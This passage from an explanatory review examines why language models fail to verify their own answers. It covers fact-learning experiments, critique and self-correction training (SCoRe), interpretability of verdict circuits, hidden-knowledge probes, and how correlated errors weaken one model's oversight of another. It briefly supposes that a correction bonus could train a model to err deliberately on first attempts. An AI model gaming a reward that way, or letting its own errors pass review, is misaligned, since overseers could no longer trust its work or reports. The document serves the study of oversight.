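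### Forgetting and updating facts

In the second phase, the researchers continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed quickly. Their ability to verify the facts declined more slowly and then levelled off, remaining higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. A model that can no longer state a fact may therefore still recognise it.

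In the third phase, Davidson and colleagues returned to models that had learned the original facts and changed the answer in every training sentence. The models soon generated only the new answer but still approved both the old and the new one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state and attribute it to the training text, which contained the new fact but no statement that the old one was false.

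A model that has read both statements about Hoibalbali could reasonably accept both without contradiction, because a substance can cure two diseases. The results are more worrying for facts that allow only one answer, such as who currently holds an office. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made errors of this kind with neighbouring weeks of the Billboard chart, where only one song can hold a given position in a given week.

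All of this training took place after the models' original pretraining and used short, clear sentences, whereas facts in ordinary text are scattered and often only implied. Davidson and colleagues expect the gap to be at least as large under those conditions, but did not test this directly.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Researchers outside OpenAI and Google can't control the training data of those companies' largest models, so Davidson and colleagues used the amount of public coverage as a stand-in when they tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. For each year, they sampled 100 closing values of the S&P 500, 50 final basketball scores and 40 lottery draws. To make false versions, they shifted the closing values by up to 2%, changed the basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, and replaced two of the five main numbers in each lottery draw.

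As coverage increased, the models passed through the same stages as with the invented facts. But coverage is only a rough measure of training, and the years differ in other ways.

The averages give less support to the idea that models recognise facts they can't recall. Suppose a model correctly judges every fact it can state and guesses at random on the rest. GPT 5.4 stated 45% of the facts correctly, so it would get 45% of verdicts right from knowledge and half of the other 55% by luck, for a total of 72.5%, and it actually got 73%. The table shows the same calculation for the other models.

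| Model | Facts stated correctly | Verdicts right | Expected from knowing and guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

Five of the six models are within two points of the expected figure, so on average they showed almost no ability to recognise facts beyond those they could state. This ability does appear in parts of the data, such as basketball games from around 2013, where GPT 5.4 got 84% of verdicts right and the expected figure was 75%. But if its overall average is close to the expected figure, it must have done worse than expected on other parts. Lottery numbers are a likely example, since GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false numbers in 40% of cases.

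The calculation also casts doubt on Davidson and colleagues' claim that the gap widens with distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. They measure the gap by subtracting the first column from the second, which gives 28 points for GPT 5.4 and 33 for GPT 5.4 mini. This difference would grow in a smaller model even if the model recognised nothing extra, because it knows fewer facts and so gets more verdicts right by luck.

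GPT 5.4 nano's verdicts were worse than guessing. It often declined to state a lottery result but never declined to give a verdict. Longer reasoning mostly made GPT 5.4 mini more willing to approve values. It approved 91% of true values, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of false ones, down from 54%.

### Learning to write critiques

Training a model to write fuller critiques might also improve its problem solving, since a bare verdict gives it little to learn from. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to imitate critiques written by GPT-4o. Each of the 50,000 examples contained a question, an answer of uncertain quality and a critique. In one, the answer wrongly lists making eggs and sperm among the roles of mitosis, a type of cell division, and the critique points out that a different process, meiosis, makes them.

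The models trained only on writing critiques, but in the test they answered questions directly. The table compares their average accuracy on six mathematics tests, in percent, with that of models trained in the ordinary way, by imitating answers.

| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Imitating the original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
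| Imitating answers that GPT-4o approved | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Writing critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Critique training raised accuracy by 7 to 19 points over the untrained models and outperformed every kind of imitation training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2% when trained on shorter critiques, so longer training text does not fully explain the gain. The same model scored 55.1% when trained on critiques of its own solutions, nearly as high as with critiques of the original answers.

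These gains come partly from learning mathematics from a stronger model, since GPT-4o's critiques often contain the correct reasoning. The best control for this is training models to imitate GPT-4o's own answers. Critique training beat that control by 3.5 to 11.8 points, even though Wang and colleagues found mistakes in about 20% of the 50 critiques they inspected. This suggests that the form of the training matters.

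They did not measure whether the models became better at judging solutions, even though that is all the method trains. The nearest evidence is an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B critiqued and redid its own answers after the training. This lowered its accuracy on the MATH test by 0.6 to 1.7 points compared with answering directly under the same sampling settings. On a second test, self-critique also usually lowered accuracy, but it raised accuracy by up to 0.5 points at the most random setting.

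Training on critiques improved the model's first answers a good deal but did not teach it to check them reliably. When asked how many ways one of four coloured bowls can be paired with one of four coloured glasses, the model answered 1 in one attempt and approved its answer. In another attempt, it correctly answered 16 but rejected its answer.

Lin and colleagues provide some evidence that critique training improves judging itself. When prompted to give an analysis before the verdict, the two 13-billion-parameter specialist critics in CriticBench, Auto-J and UltraCM, reached F1 scores of 65% and 61%. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-3.5 scored about 51% and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMa-2 chat model 43%.

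CriticBench concludes that critique training works, and the scores are impressive for models of that size. However, GPT-3.5 reached about 70% when asked only for a verdict, and calling every answer wrong would have scored about 68%. CriticBench also did not compare the critics with the same models before critique training. It did not test whether the critics could answer the questions or correct wrong answers, so its evidence covers only critique.

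### Learning to correct

If training a model to solve or critique problems doesn't reliably teach it to correct itself, correction can be trained directly. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics problems in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model solved a problem, was asked to fix any errors without being told whether its answer was right, and then tried again.

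In one example, the model has to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. Its first attempt multiplies the numbers to get 192 but wrongly gives the remainder as 1. Its second attempt replaces the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. The product is then 24, and the model correctly gives the remainder as 3.

The researchers first tried imitation, training the original model on its own successful corrections. In another version, they trained it on wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problems. They also tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right. The table compares these methods with the researchers' own method, SCoRe, on 500 problems. The last two columns are shares of all the problems, not of the wrong or right answers.

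| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change (points) | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitating wrong and right answers paired together | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
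| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on solving alone | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 | – | – |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues found two reasons why imitation failed. One is that the training examples contain the original model's errors, but the trained model makes somewhat different ones. As training on paired answers went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts and worse at correcting its own.

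The other reason is that the model can learn not to correct at all. On the training problems, it can do equally well by improving its second attempt or by getting the first one right and repeating it, and repeating is easier to learn. When the researchers combined the paired examples with examples of right answers that stayed right, the model's second attempt never changed whether its answer was right.

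Ordinary reinforcement learning solves the mismatch, because the model practises on its current errors, but it still drifted towards leaving answers unchanged. SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts move away from those of the original model. This forces any improvement to come from revision. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus:

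bonus = α × (reward for the second attempt − reward for the first)

The constant α is positive and ideally greater than 1. If α is 2 and a right answer earns 1, the second attempt earns 1 + 2 = 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, and −2 for changing a right one to a wrong one. SCoRe's first attempts became more accurate, even though such a bonus might train a model to get its first attempt wrong and then correct it.

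SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. Revision lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe-trained model's by 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The share of wrong answers fixed also rose, from about 10% to 14.5%, even though the remaining errors were probably harder to fix.

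Training only on solving carried over partly to correction. Revision lowered the trained model's accuracy by 2.4 points, from a starting accuracy of 61.8%. If the model had fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the untrained model's rates, its accuracy would have fallen by about 15 points. It may have judged its answers better or simply changed fewer of them, but we can't tell which without its own rates of fixing and spoiling.

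Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison in programming with Gemini 1.0 Pro. Training on paired answers raised the model's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. When each trained model revised its own programs, the pair-trained model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while the SCoRe-trained model's rose by 12.2. The pair-trained model's skill at correcting another model's errors therefore did not carry over to its own.

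This helps explain why imitation looked more successful in *Self-Correction Bench*, where training on reasoning traces reduced the blind spot for errors the experimenter had planted. Planted errors resemble another model's mistakes more than the trained model's own.

SCoRe also outperformed a majority vote with the same number of responses. With 32 responses per mathematics problem, voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the responses for first attempts and half for corrections raised it by 10.5 points. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, and further rounds may help less.

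### What each kind of training improved

The grid shows which skills each experiment trained and which improved. Few of the experiments measured all three skills, and judging was measured least often. For example, the model trained with SCoRe seldom changed right answers to wrong ones, but nobody tested how well it could tell them apart. It may have recognised the right answers, or it may have avoided changing answers in general. SCoRe also rewarded first attempts, so the model's improvement at solving problems is not clear evidence that training in correction carried over.

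| What the researchers trained | Solving or stating | Judging | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving mathematics (Chen and colleagues) | Hardly improved at 1.5B by majority vote; no untrained scores at 3B and 7B | +0.37, −4.63 and +4.38 points at 1.5B, 3B and 7B | Marginally better recovery from inserted errors |
| Solving mathematics (Kumar and colleagues) | 52.6% to 61.8% | Not measured | Loss from revision shrank from 11.2 to 2.4 points |
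| Judging own solutions (Chen and colleagues) | About level with practice at solving | +16.73, +5.87 and +5.04 points | Much better recovery from inserted errors |
| Writing critiques (Wang and colleagues) | +7 to +19 points | Not measured | Self-critique usually lowered accuracy; no score from before training |
| Specialist critics (Lin and colleagues) | Not measured | F1 of 65% and 61%; no score from before training | Not measured |
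| Correcting mathematics by imitating paired answers (Kumar and colleagues) | No improvement | Not measured | From a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 1.8 |
| Correcting mathematics by SCoRe (Kumar and colleagues) | 52.6% to 60.0%, but training also rewarded this | Not measured | From a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4 |
| Reading statements of invented facts (Davidson and colleagues) | Learned later and lost sooner | Learned sooner and kept longer; old answers still approved after an update | Not measured |

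## Explanations from theory and from inside the network

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. At each token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. The total has no term that compares one prediction with another. Training can therefore reduce the loss greatly without making a model's answers agree with its verdicts.

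### Two separate predictions

A model that answers a question and then judges the answer is making two different predictions. For the capital of Australia, they are:

- P("Canberra" | "What is the capital of Australia?")
- P("true" | "True or false: the capital of Australia is Canberra.")

If all the writers of the training text held the same beliefs and always wrote in line with them, these probabilities would be linked, and a model that predicted the text perfectly would reproduce the link. The probabilities would still not be equal, because a correct answer in rare wording is unlikely to be generated. But real writers disagree, and people who write quizzes often include popular mistakes, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia. Even a perfect model of real text might therefore repeat a popular mistake in casual conversation and mark it false in a quiz.

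The bigger problem is that training data are finite. Suppose the training text contains "the capital of Australia is Canberra" 10,000 times but only two true-or-false questions about that fact. If the model's probability for "Canberra" falls from 0.95 to 0.94, the total loss rises by 10,000 × ln(0.95/0.94), or about 106. If the model merely guesses on both questions, giving "true" a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.99, the loss rises by 2 × ln(0.99/0.50), or about 1.4, which is less than a seventieth as much.

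The two quiz items therefore teach the model almost nothing about Canberra. It has to base its verdict on what it learned from other true-or-false items and from the plain statements. This often works, because the same network makes both predictions. The models that Davidson and colleagues trained on invented facts saw only statements, yet most learned to give verdicts and later learned to give answers.

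But this kind of transfer can fail. Davidson and colleagues describe a "multi-verse" state, in which models approve both an old fact and its replacement, and relate it to a wider failure of models to infer what their training text implies. In a well-known example of that failure, models trained on "A is B" don't learn "B is A". Later training may reward good answers or good verdicts, but it links the two directly only if developers reward agreement between them, as Li and colleagues did with Alpaca.

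Rodriguez and colleagues note that language models have no internally consistent belief about which answers are correct. On this view, it is surprising that the two predictions agree as often as they do. The argument explains why they can disagree, but it doesn't predict the size or direction of the gap.

### Why a verdict needs less than an answer

A verdict takes a single choice, while each extra token in an answer adds another chance of error. If a name has four tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 80% once the earlier ones are in place, it will produce the whole name only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time, whereas guessing between two verdicts at random would be right 50% of the time. Davidson and colleagues also cite a result from statistical learning theory that learning a boundary between two classes is generally easier than learning the full distribution of the data.

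A candidate answer can also help the model recall relevant facts. To answer the question about Australia, the model has to recall the capital from the country's name. When the prompt already contains "Canberra", the model can also use whatever it learned from text about Canberra.

The same clue can mislead. "Sydney" and "Australia" often appear together in text, so a model that relies partly on association may rate Sydney as plausible too. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave the answer "BMW" a 76% probability and "Volvo Buses" almost none.

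When the researchers asked the model whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it gave "correct" a probability of 98%, even though it would hardly ever produce that answer itself. It also gave "correct" a probability of 98% for "BMW Group", the wrong answer, so these probabilities did not distinguish the right company from the wrong one.

### Where a small network checks a sum

Other researchers have looked inside the network for the causes of bad verdicts. Current language models pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers have computed for that token and earlier ones, but nothing from the layers above it, so the order of the network's computations matters.

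In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small open models judge solutions to simple arithmetic problems. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution gives the sum 5 + 8 = 13, followed by a concluding sentence that Jane has 13 apples. The model then completes "The above reasoning is" with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The researchers put an error in the sum, in the concluding sentence, or in both with the same wrong number.

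| Model | Error in the sum only | Error in the conclusion only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

These scores give the percentage of solution pairs in which the model rejects the faulty solution and approves the sound one. Random guessing would score 25%, and approving everything would score zero. The low scores in the last column therefore reflect a strong tendency to approve.

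All four models gave the right total 100% of the time when the text stopped at the equals sign. Yet they usually approved a solution stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane therefore has 16 apples.

To find the parts of the network behind the verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues used a faster version of activation patching. In the full method, researchers run the model on a faulty solution and a sound one, copy one component's activations from the faulty run into the sound run, and measure how far the verdict moves towards "invalid". Repeating this for every component takes a lot of computation, so Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated the effect of each connection between components from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. They then added connections in order of influence until these alone reproduced the full model's preference between "valid" and "invalid",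 which took fewer than 0.1% of the connections.

Most of these connections were in the middle layers, at the point where the solution states its conclusion. They included attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Some heads responded strongly when the number in the conclusion matched the number in the sum, and the researchers call these consistency heads. One of them is in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers. A head like this can detect a mismatch between 13 and 16, but it detects none when both numbers are 16.

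The connections that computed the sum were mostly in higher layers. The researchers confirmed this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to extract information from a model's activations. When a solution stated a wrong total, the probe could reliably read the correct total only from the higher layers. The middle layers had already compared 16 with 16 before the network computed the correct total, 13.

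### Changing the verdict from inside

In one of two interventions that tested this account, Bertolazzi and colleagues took solutions with the same error in both places and replaced the attention patterns of a few consistency heads with patterns from a solution where the two numbers differed. Detection improved substantially in all four models, although the researchers had to multiply the new patterns by more than three. This is good evidence that the heads influence the verdict, but it doesn't show that the models became better at checking, because the inserted patterns came from solutions that the models already classified as invalid.

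In the other, more informative intervention, the researchers added the activations from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where the correct total is readable, to layer 1 at the next token. A normal network has no such connection from a later layer to an earlier one. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points from 12%, with no marked loss on solutions where only the sum was wrong. The two other models from the Qwen and Phi families also improved a lot, but Llama gained less.

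The differences between models only partly fit the explanation. The probe had some success recovering the correct total from the middle layers of Phi-3-Mini, the model that caught the most repeated errors. But it also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math, the model that caught the fewest.

The experiments cover only the addition of two single-digit numbers, and the method for finding the connections is an approximation that may miss some. The model also had to give its verdict as the next word. A model that writes out its working can do what the second intervention did without being altered, because once it has written "13", the number re-enters the bottom of the network as text and the early layers can compare it with 16. The layer explanation may therefore matter much less for reasoning models, although GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored lower in CriticBench when a prompt without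 worked examples asked for an analysis first.

### Knowledge that shows inside the model but not in its answers

A probe can also test whether a network contains factual information that its answers do not reveal. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, found that models from the LLaMA family had different internal states when processing a genuine answer and a made-up one. Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers that a model had generated.

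A probe like this might only detect that the model is unsure, so Gekhman and colleagues tested whether a probe could rank different answers to the same question. They define knowledge as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states ranks answers better than any score based on its output probabilities.

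The Volvo question had two acceptable answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one acceptable and one wrong answer. Gemma's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, its verdicts ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. But the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only a 46.5% chance of being right, so as a yes-or-no checker with a 50% threshold it would have rejected every answer.

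The full test used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If a model never produced the reference answer, they added it to the list of answers.

The probe beat every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its knowledge score was 40% higher in relative terms than the best output-based score. For example, a model whose output ranked half of the pairs correctly would reach 70% with the probe. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral, the third model.

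The model's verdict was the best output-based score in every comparison, ahead of its probability of generating the answer. The models thus judged facts better than they produced them, and the probe's judgments were better than the models' verdicts.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. That would seldom happen by chance. The published counts suggest that the questions about spouses had an average of more than 200 different candidate answers each.

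This knowledge was hard to use. Greedy decoding, which takes the model's most probable word at each step, gave 21.2% right answers on average. Letting the probe pick from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the reference answers to the list raised it to 32.0%. A perfect chooser would have scored 44.3% on the samples alone, so the probe missed the right answer nearly half the time when the samples contained one.

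### Does the probe add knowledge of its own?

The probe learned from 2,000 questions with labelled answers, so some of its success may come from that training rather than from the model. To reduce this risk, Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe, which limits what it can learn, and tested it on facts that did not overlap with the training facts. Such a simple classifier is very unlikely to have learned whom one person married from examples of other people's marriages. Halving the number of training questions also made little difference.

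However, the probe might have learned to favour the style of the reference answers, which is also the style of the answers that the researchers later added by hand. For training, they kept only questions on which the model's own answer matched the reference wording exactly, and drew the wrong answers from more random samples. Such a preference would matter less for questions about spouses, where right and wrong answers are both plain names.

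The comparison also favoured the probe, which was trained on 2,000 labelled examples, while the model gave its verdicts from a single prompt with no training on these kinds of question. Some of the 40% may therefore be due to the probe's training. A fairer comparison would train the model to give verdicts using the same examples. Running the probe on a model that had never seen the facts would show how much the probe can achieve by itself.

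The experiment also could not fully establish hidden knowledge as defined, because the definition requires the internal score to beat every possible output-based score and the study compared it with only three. Asking the models for numerical ratings worked badly in early trials, but a different prompt, or reasoning before the verdict, might bring out some of the same knowledge. The results are strong evidence that these models' activations contain usable information about facts that ordinary prompting misses, but weaker evidence that the 40% figure measures what the models know.

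### Sharpening

If a model's verdicts or internal states contain knowledge that its answers lack, training the model on its own best answers might bring some of that knowledge into its first attempts. This training cannot add information, because the model learns only from its own output. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose that it makes existing knowledge easier to access, a process they call sharpening. The model scores its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

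Their theory mostly uses the simplest possible score, the probability the model gives to a complete answer. A model can calculate this for any given answer in a single pass. Finding the most probable answer is harder, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Huang, Block and colleagues show that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, like the hard problems behind the Sudoku comparison.

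Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with X 60% of the time and with Y 40% of the time. X has three equally likely continuations, so each answer that starts with X has a probability of 20%. Y has only one continuation, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding starts with X and ends on a 20% answer. The researchers prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable answer when that answer has a probability above 50%, so sharpening only has to raise that probability past this point.

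The number of samples this takes depends on the coverage coefficient, which is the average of 1/p over the questions, where p is the probability of the most probable answer to a question. If p is 1% for every question, the coefficient is 100. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples comes close to that limit if the network can represent the new distribution of answers. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can need fewer samples, under further assumptions about the model.

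The theory is useful in practice only if the most probable answers are also good. This seems to hold fairly well in mathematics. Phi-3.5-Mini tended to assign higher probabilities to correct solutions to competition problems than to wrong ones. Across seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 answers often beat greedy decoding.

Sharpening is less promising for facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried picking the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers, and accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 22.3%. On the Volvo question, sharpening would make the model more likely to answer incorrectly, since its most probable answer is "BMW". And if a model never produces the right answer in 1,000 attempts, training on those samples can't reinforce it.

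The "verifier" in this theory is also a score rather than a verdict, and the score comes from the same prediction that generates the answer. The theory therefore explains how a model can fail to find an answer that it rates highly, but not why ChatGPT would answer 15 and then deny that 7 + 8 = 15.

### A gap that drives learning and then closes

In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) model how self-improvement training proceeds. They measure a model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, Uₛ, and about answers selected using its own ratings, Uᵥ. Both are averages of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a complete answer, so lower values are better. The solver-verifier gap is G = Uₛ − Uᵥ.

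The model assumes that the gap drives improvement in both, with the solver improving faster:

- dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b)
- dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b), with α greater than β

Here t is training time, and k and b are constants that describe how strongly a gap of a given size drives learning. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate at which the gap changes, and solving that gives

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) × e^(−k(α − β)t)

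where G₀ is the initial gap. The gap shrinks quickly at first and then levels off at b/k, which need not be zero.

If Uₛ starts at 1.0 and Uᵥ at 0.6, with α = 2, β = 1, k = 1 and b = 0.1, the gap between them falls from 0.40 to about 0.21 after one unit of time and eventually to 0.10. Uₛ ends at 0.4 and Uᵥ at 0.3. Training then stops helping, even though the verifier is still slightly ahead.

Sun, Liang and colleagues call their approach phenomenological, meaning that they chose equations to fit the observed behaviour rather than deriving them from how networks learn. They report that uncertainty followed exponential curves in several models. In Phi-4-mini, the gap's rate of change was roughly linear in the gap's size, as the equations require. They also extend the equations to training with help from an outside verifier, and find that the timing of this help matters little.

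With the verifier's starting level fixed, the equations imply that a solver that starts worse, and so has a larger initial gap, ends up better. This looks implausible. If Uₛ starts at 1.2 in the example above instead of 1.0, it ends at 0.2 instead of 0.4. The constants would probably differ between two real models, so this result is a poor guide to which of them to train.

Low uncertainty is also different from accuracy, so a model that becomes more certain of "BMW" improves by this measure whether or not that answer is correct. Li and colleagues' consistency training provides a rough check using accuracy, although it selected examples by a different rule. Alpaca-30B's verdicts were 16 points more accurate than its answers before training. This gap narrowed to 11 points after the first and second rounds, then widened to 14.5 points after the third.

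The equations also assume that the model is initially better at verifying answers than at generating them, which Song and colleagues' results on trivia do not support. Without a useful gap between the two abilities, the theory predicts no improvement.

### Matching the explanations to the findings

The explanations cover different failures, and several could be true at once. The table compares them with results from the earlier experiments.

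| Explanation | Findings it fits | Findings it does not explain | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and verdicts are separate predictions | Disagreement in both directions; approval of both an old fact and its replacement | The size and direction of a particular gap | Open models of up to 14B; similar behaviour in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 |
| A verdict needs less than an answer | Recognition of supplied facts that a model cannot state | GPT-4 judging worse than it answered on counting questions | The same models, and three models of 7B to 9B |
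| The network checks before it has computed the sum | Approval of wrong sums that the model can do | Rejection of right answers; wrong verdicts after written working | Four models of 1.5B to 3.8B |
| Internal states hold facts that the output does not show | Right answers that a model never generates but a probe ranks first | Failures in calculation and planning | Three models of 7B to 9B |
| Sharpening and the solver-verifier gap | Gains from filtering a model's own answers in mathematics | Disagreement between an answer and a verdict on it | Mostly small open models |

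Bertolazzi and colleagues' account predicts that a model will approve wrong sums, so it cannot explain why ChatGPT rejected a right one. It also does not explain why GPT-4 gave wrong verdicts on Game of 24 expressions after correctly writing out their values. A weak link between two separately learned predictions fits both cases, but it is hard to test because it fits almost any disagreement.

A full explanation would also have to account for models that agree with themselves too readily, perhaps because one misreading affects both predictions, as in Jin and colleagues' experiment with medical images. Tsui found a direction inside the network that corresponds to whose message contains an error. This suggests another cause, since the same error in the same model had different results depending on whose message contained it.

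None of the studies of internal mechanisms used a frontier model. Researchers outside the companies cannot inspect the activations of GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3, so Davidson and colleagues' results for those models show only that they behave similarly to the smaller models. Gekhman and colleagues used only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters because sampling and labelling 1,000 answers per question takes so much computation. Researchers could still run the arithmetic experiment on much larger open models, using sums that those models find hard, and compare the models' immediate verdicts with those they give after writing out their working.

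## What the evidence means for letting a model check its own work

Developers already build systems in which a model's own review is the only check on its work. Mancoridis and Hitzig mention a coding agent that writes a patch and then reviews its own changes, a pipeline that labels training data and filters out labels that look invalid, and a medical assistant that checks whether its advice included the right warnings. Draft-and-revise methods such as Self-Refine do the same with ordinary text.

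Proof-writing systems rely on checking even more, because research problems have no answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to grade its own proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model and withdrew three of them a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

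A mistaken approval does more harm in some of these systems than in others. Someone reading an assistant's draft may notice the error, but a coding agent will build its next change on it. When a model filters training data, the wrong labels that remain are the ones the model judged correct, and training on them makes the model more likely to repeat them.

### What it costs to accept one's own errors

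Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, and then checks them all. It accepts 95% of the right answers, which is 760, and 60% of the wrong ones, which is 120. Of the 880 accepted answers, 86.4% are right. Suppose another checker also accepts 95% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. It lets through 60 errors, and 92.7% of the answers it accepts are right. Accepting 60% of wrong answers rather than 30% corresponds to an odds ratio of 3.5, within the range of 2.32 to 8.53 that Jin and colleagues measured for the own-error effect.

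The difference of about 6 points means that the answers accepted by the lenient checker contain twice as many errors. This matters more when each piece of work depends on the last. If a coding agent makes ten changes in a row and its errors are independent, all ten accepted changes will be right 23% of the time with the lenient checker and 47% of the time with the stricter one.

The calculation is simpler in odds. If a is the share of answers that are right, r the share of right answers accepted and w the share of wrong answers accepted, then

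odds that an accepted answer is right = (a / (1 − a)) × (r / w)

In the example, the odds start at 4 to 1. The lenient checker raises them to 6.3 to 1 and the stricter one to 12.7 to 1. Halving w doubles the odds, but raising r from 95% to 100% barely changes them. A developer who wants to trust accepted answers should therefore care most about how many wrong answers the checker accepts.

On some tasks, models accept more than 60% of their own wrong answers. In Jin and colleagues' tests on medical images, they accepted 71.0% on average. At that rate, 84.3% of the accepted answers in the example would be right. In Oh and colleagues' trivia test, GPT-4 accepted only about 20% of the wrong answers, but other models had written those answers.

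Repeating the check does not necessarily help. Jin and colleagues also ran a five-round loop in which the model's verdict and explanation guided its next attempt. Of the answers that began wrong, the loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%, depending on the dataset, while 66.9% to 96.0% were still wrong at the end and had the model's approval.

### Why a second model helps less than expected

Having another model check the answers can catch errors that only the original model makes, but not errors that both make. Suppose the second model checks each answer by solving the question itself and comparing, and that it also fails half of the questions the original model got wrong. It then accepts a wrong answer only when both models chose the same wrong option. A four-option question has three wrong options, so if both models chose among them at random, their choices would match a third of the time. The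 second model would then accept about 17% of the original model's wrong answers.

Real models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. At that rate, the other model in the example would accept 30% of the wrong answers rather than 17%. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% if the models had chosen at random.

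Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong. But wrong keys cannot easily explain why models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on more of their errors than other pairs did. Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

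*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure corrects for this chance agreement with the same formula as Mancoridis and Hitzig, so two models with unrelated errors score 0. It counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so a near tie counts for less than a confident choice. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models of comparable accuracy from other developers.

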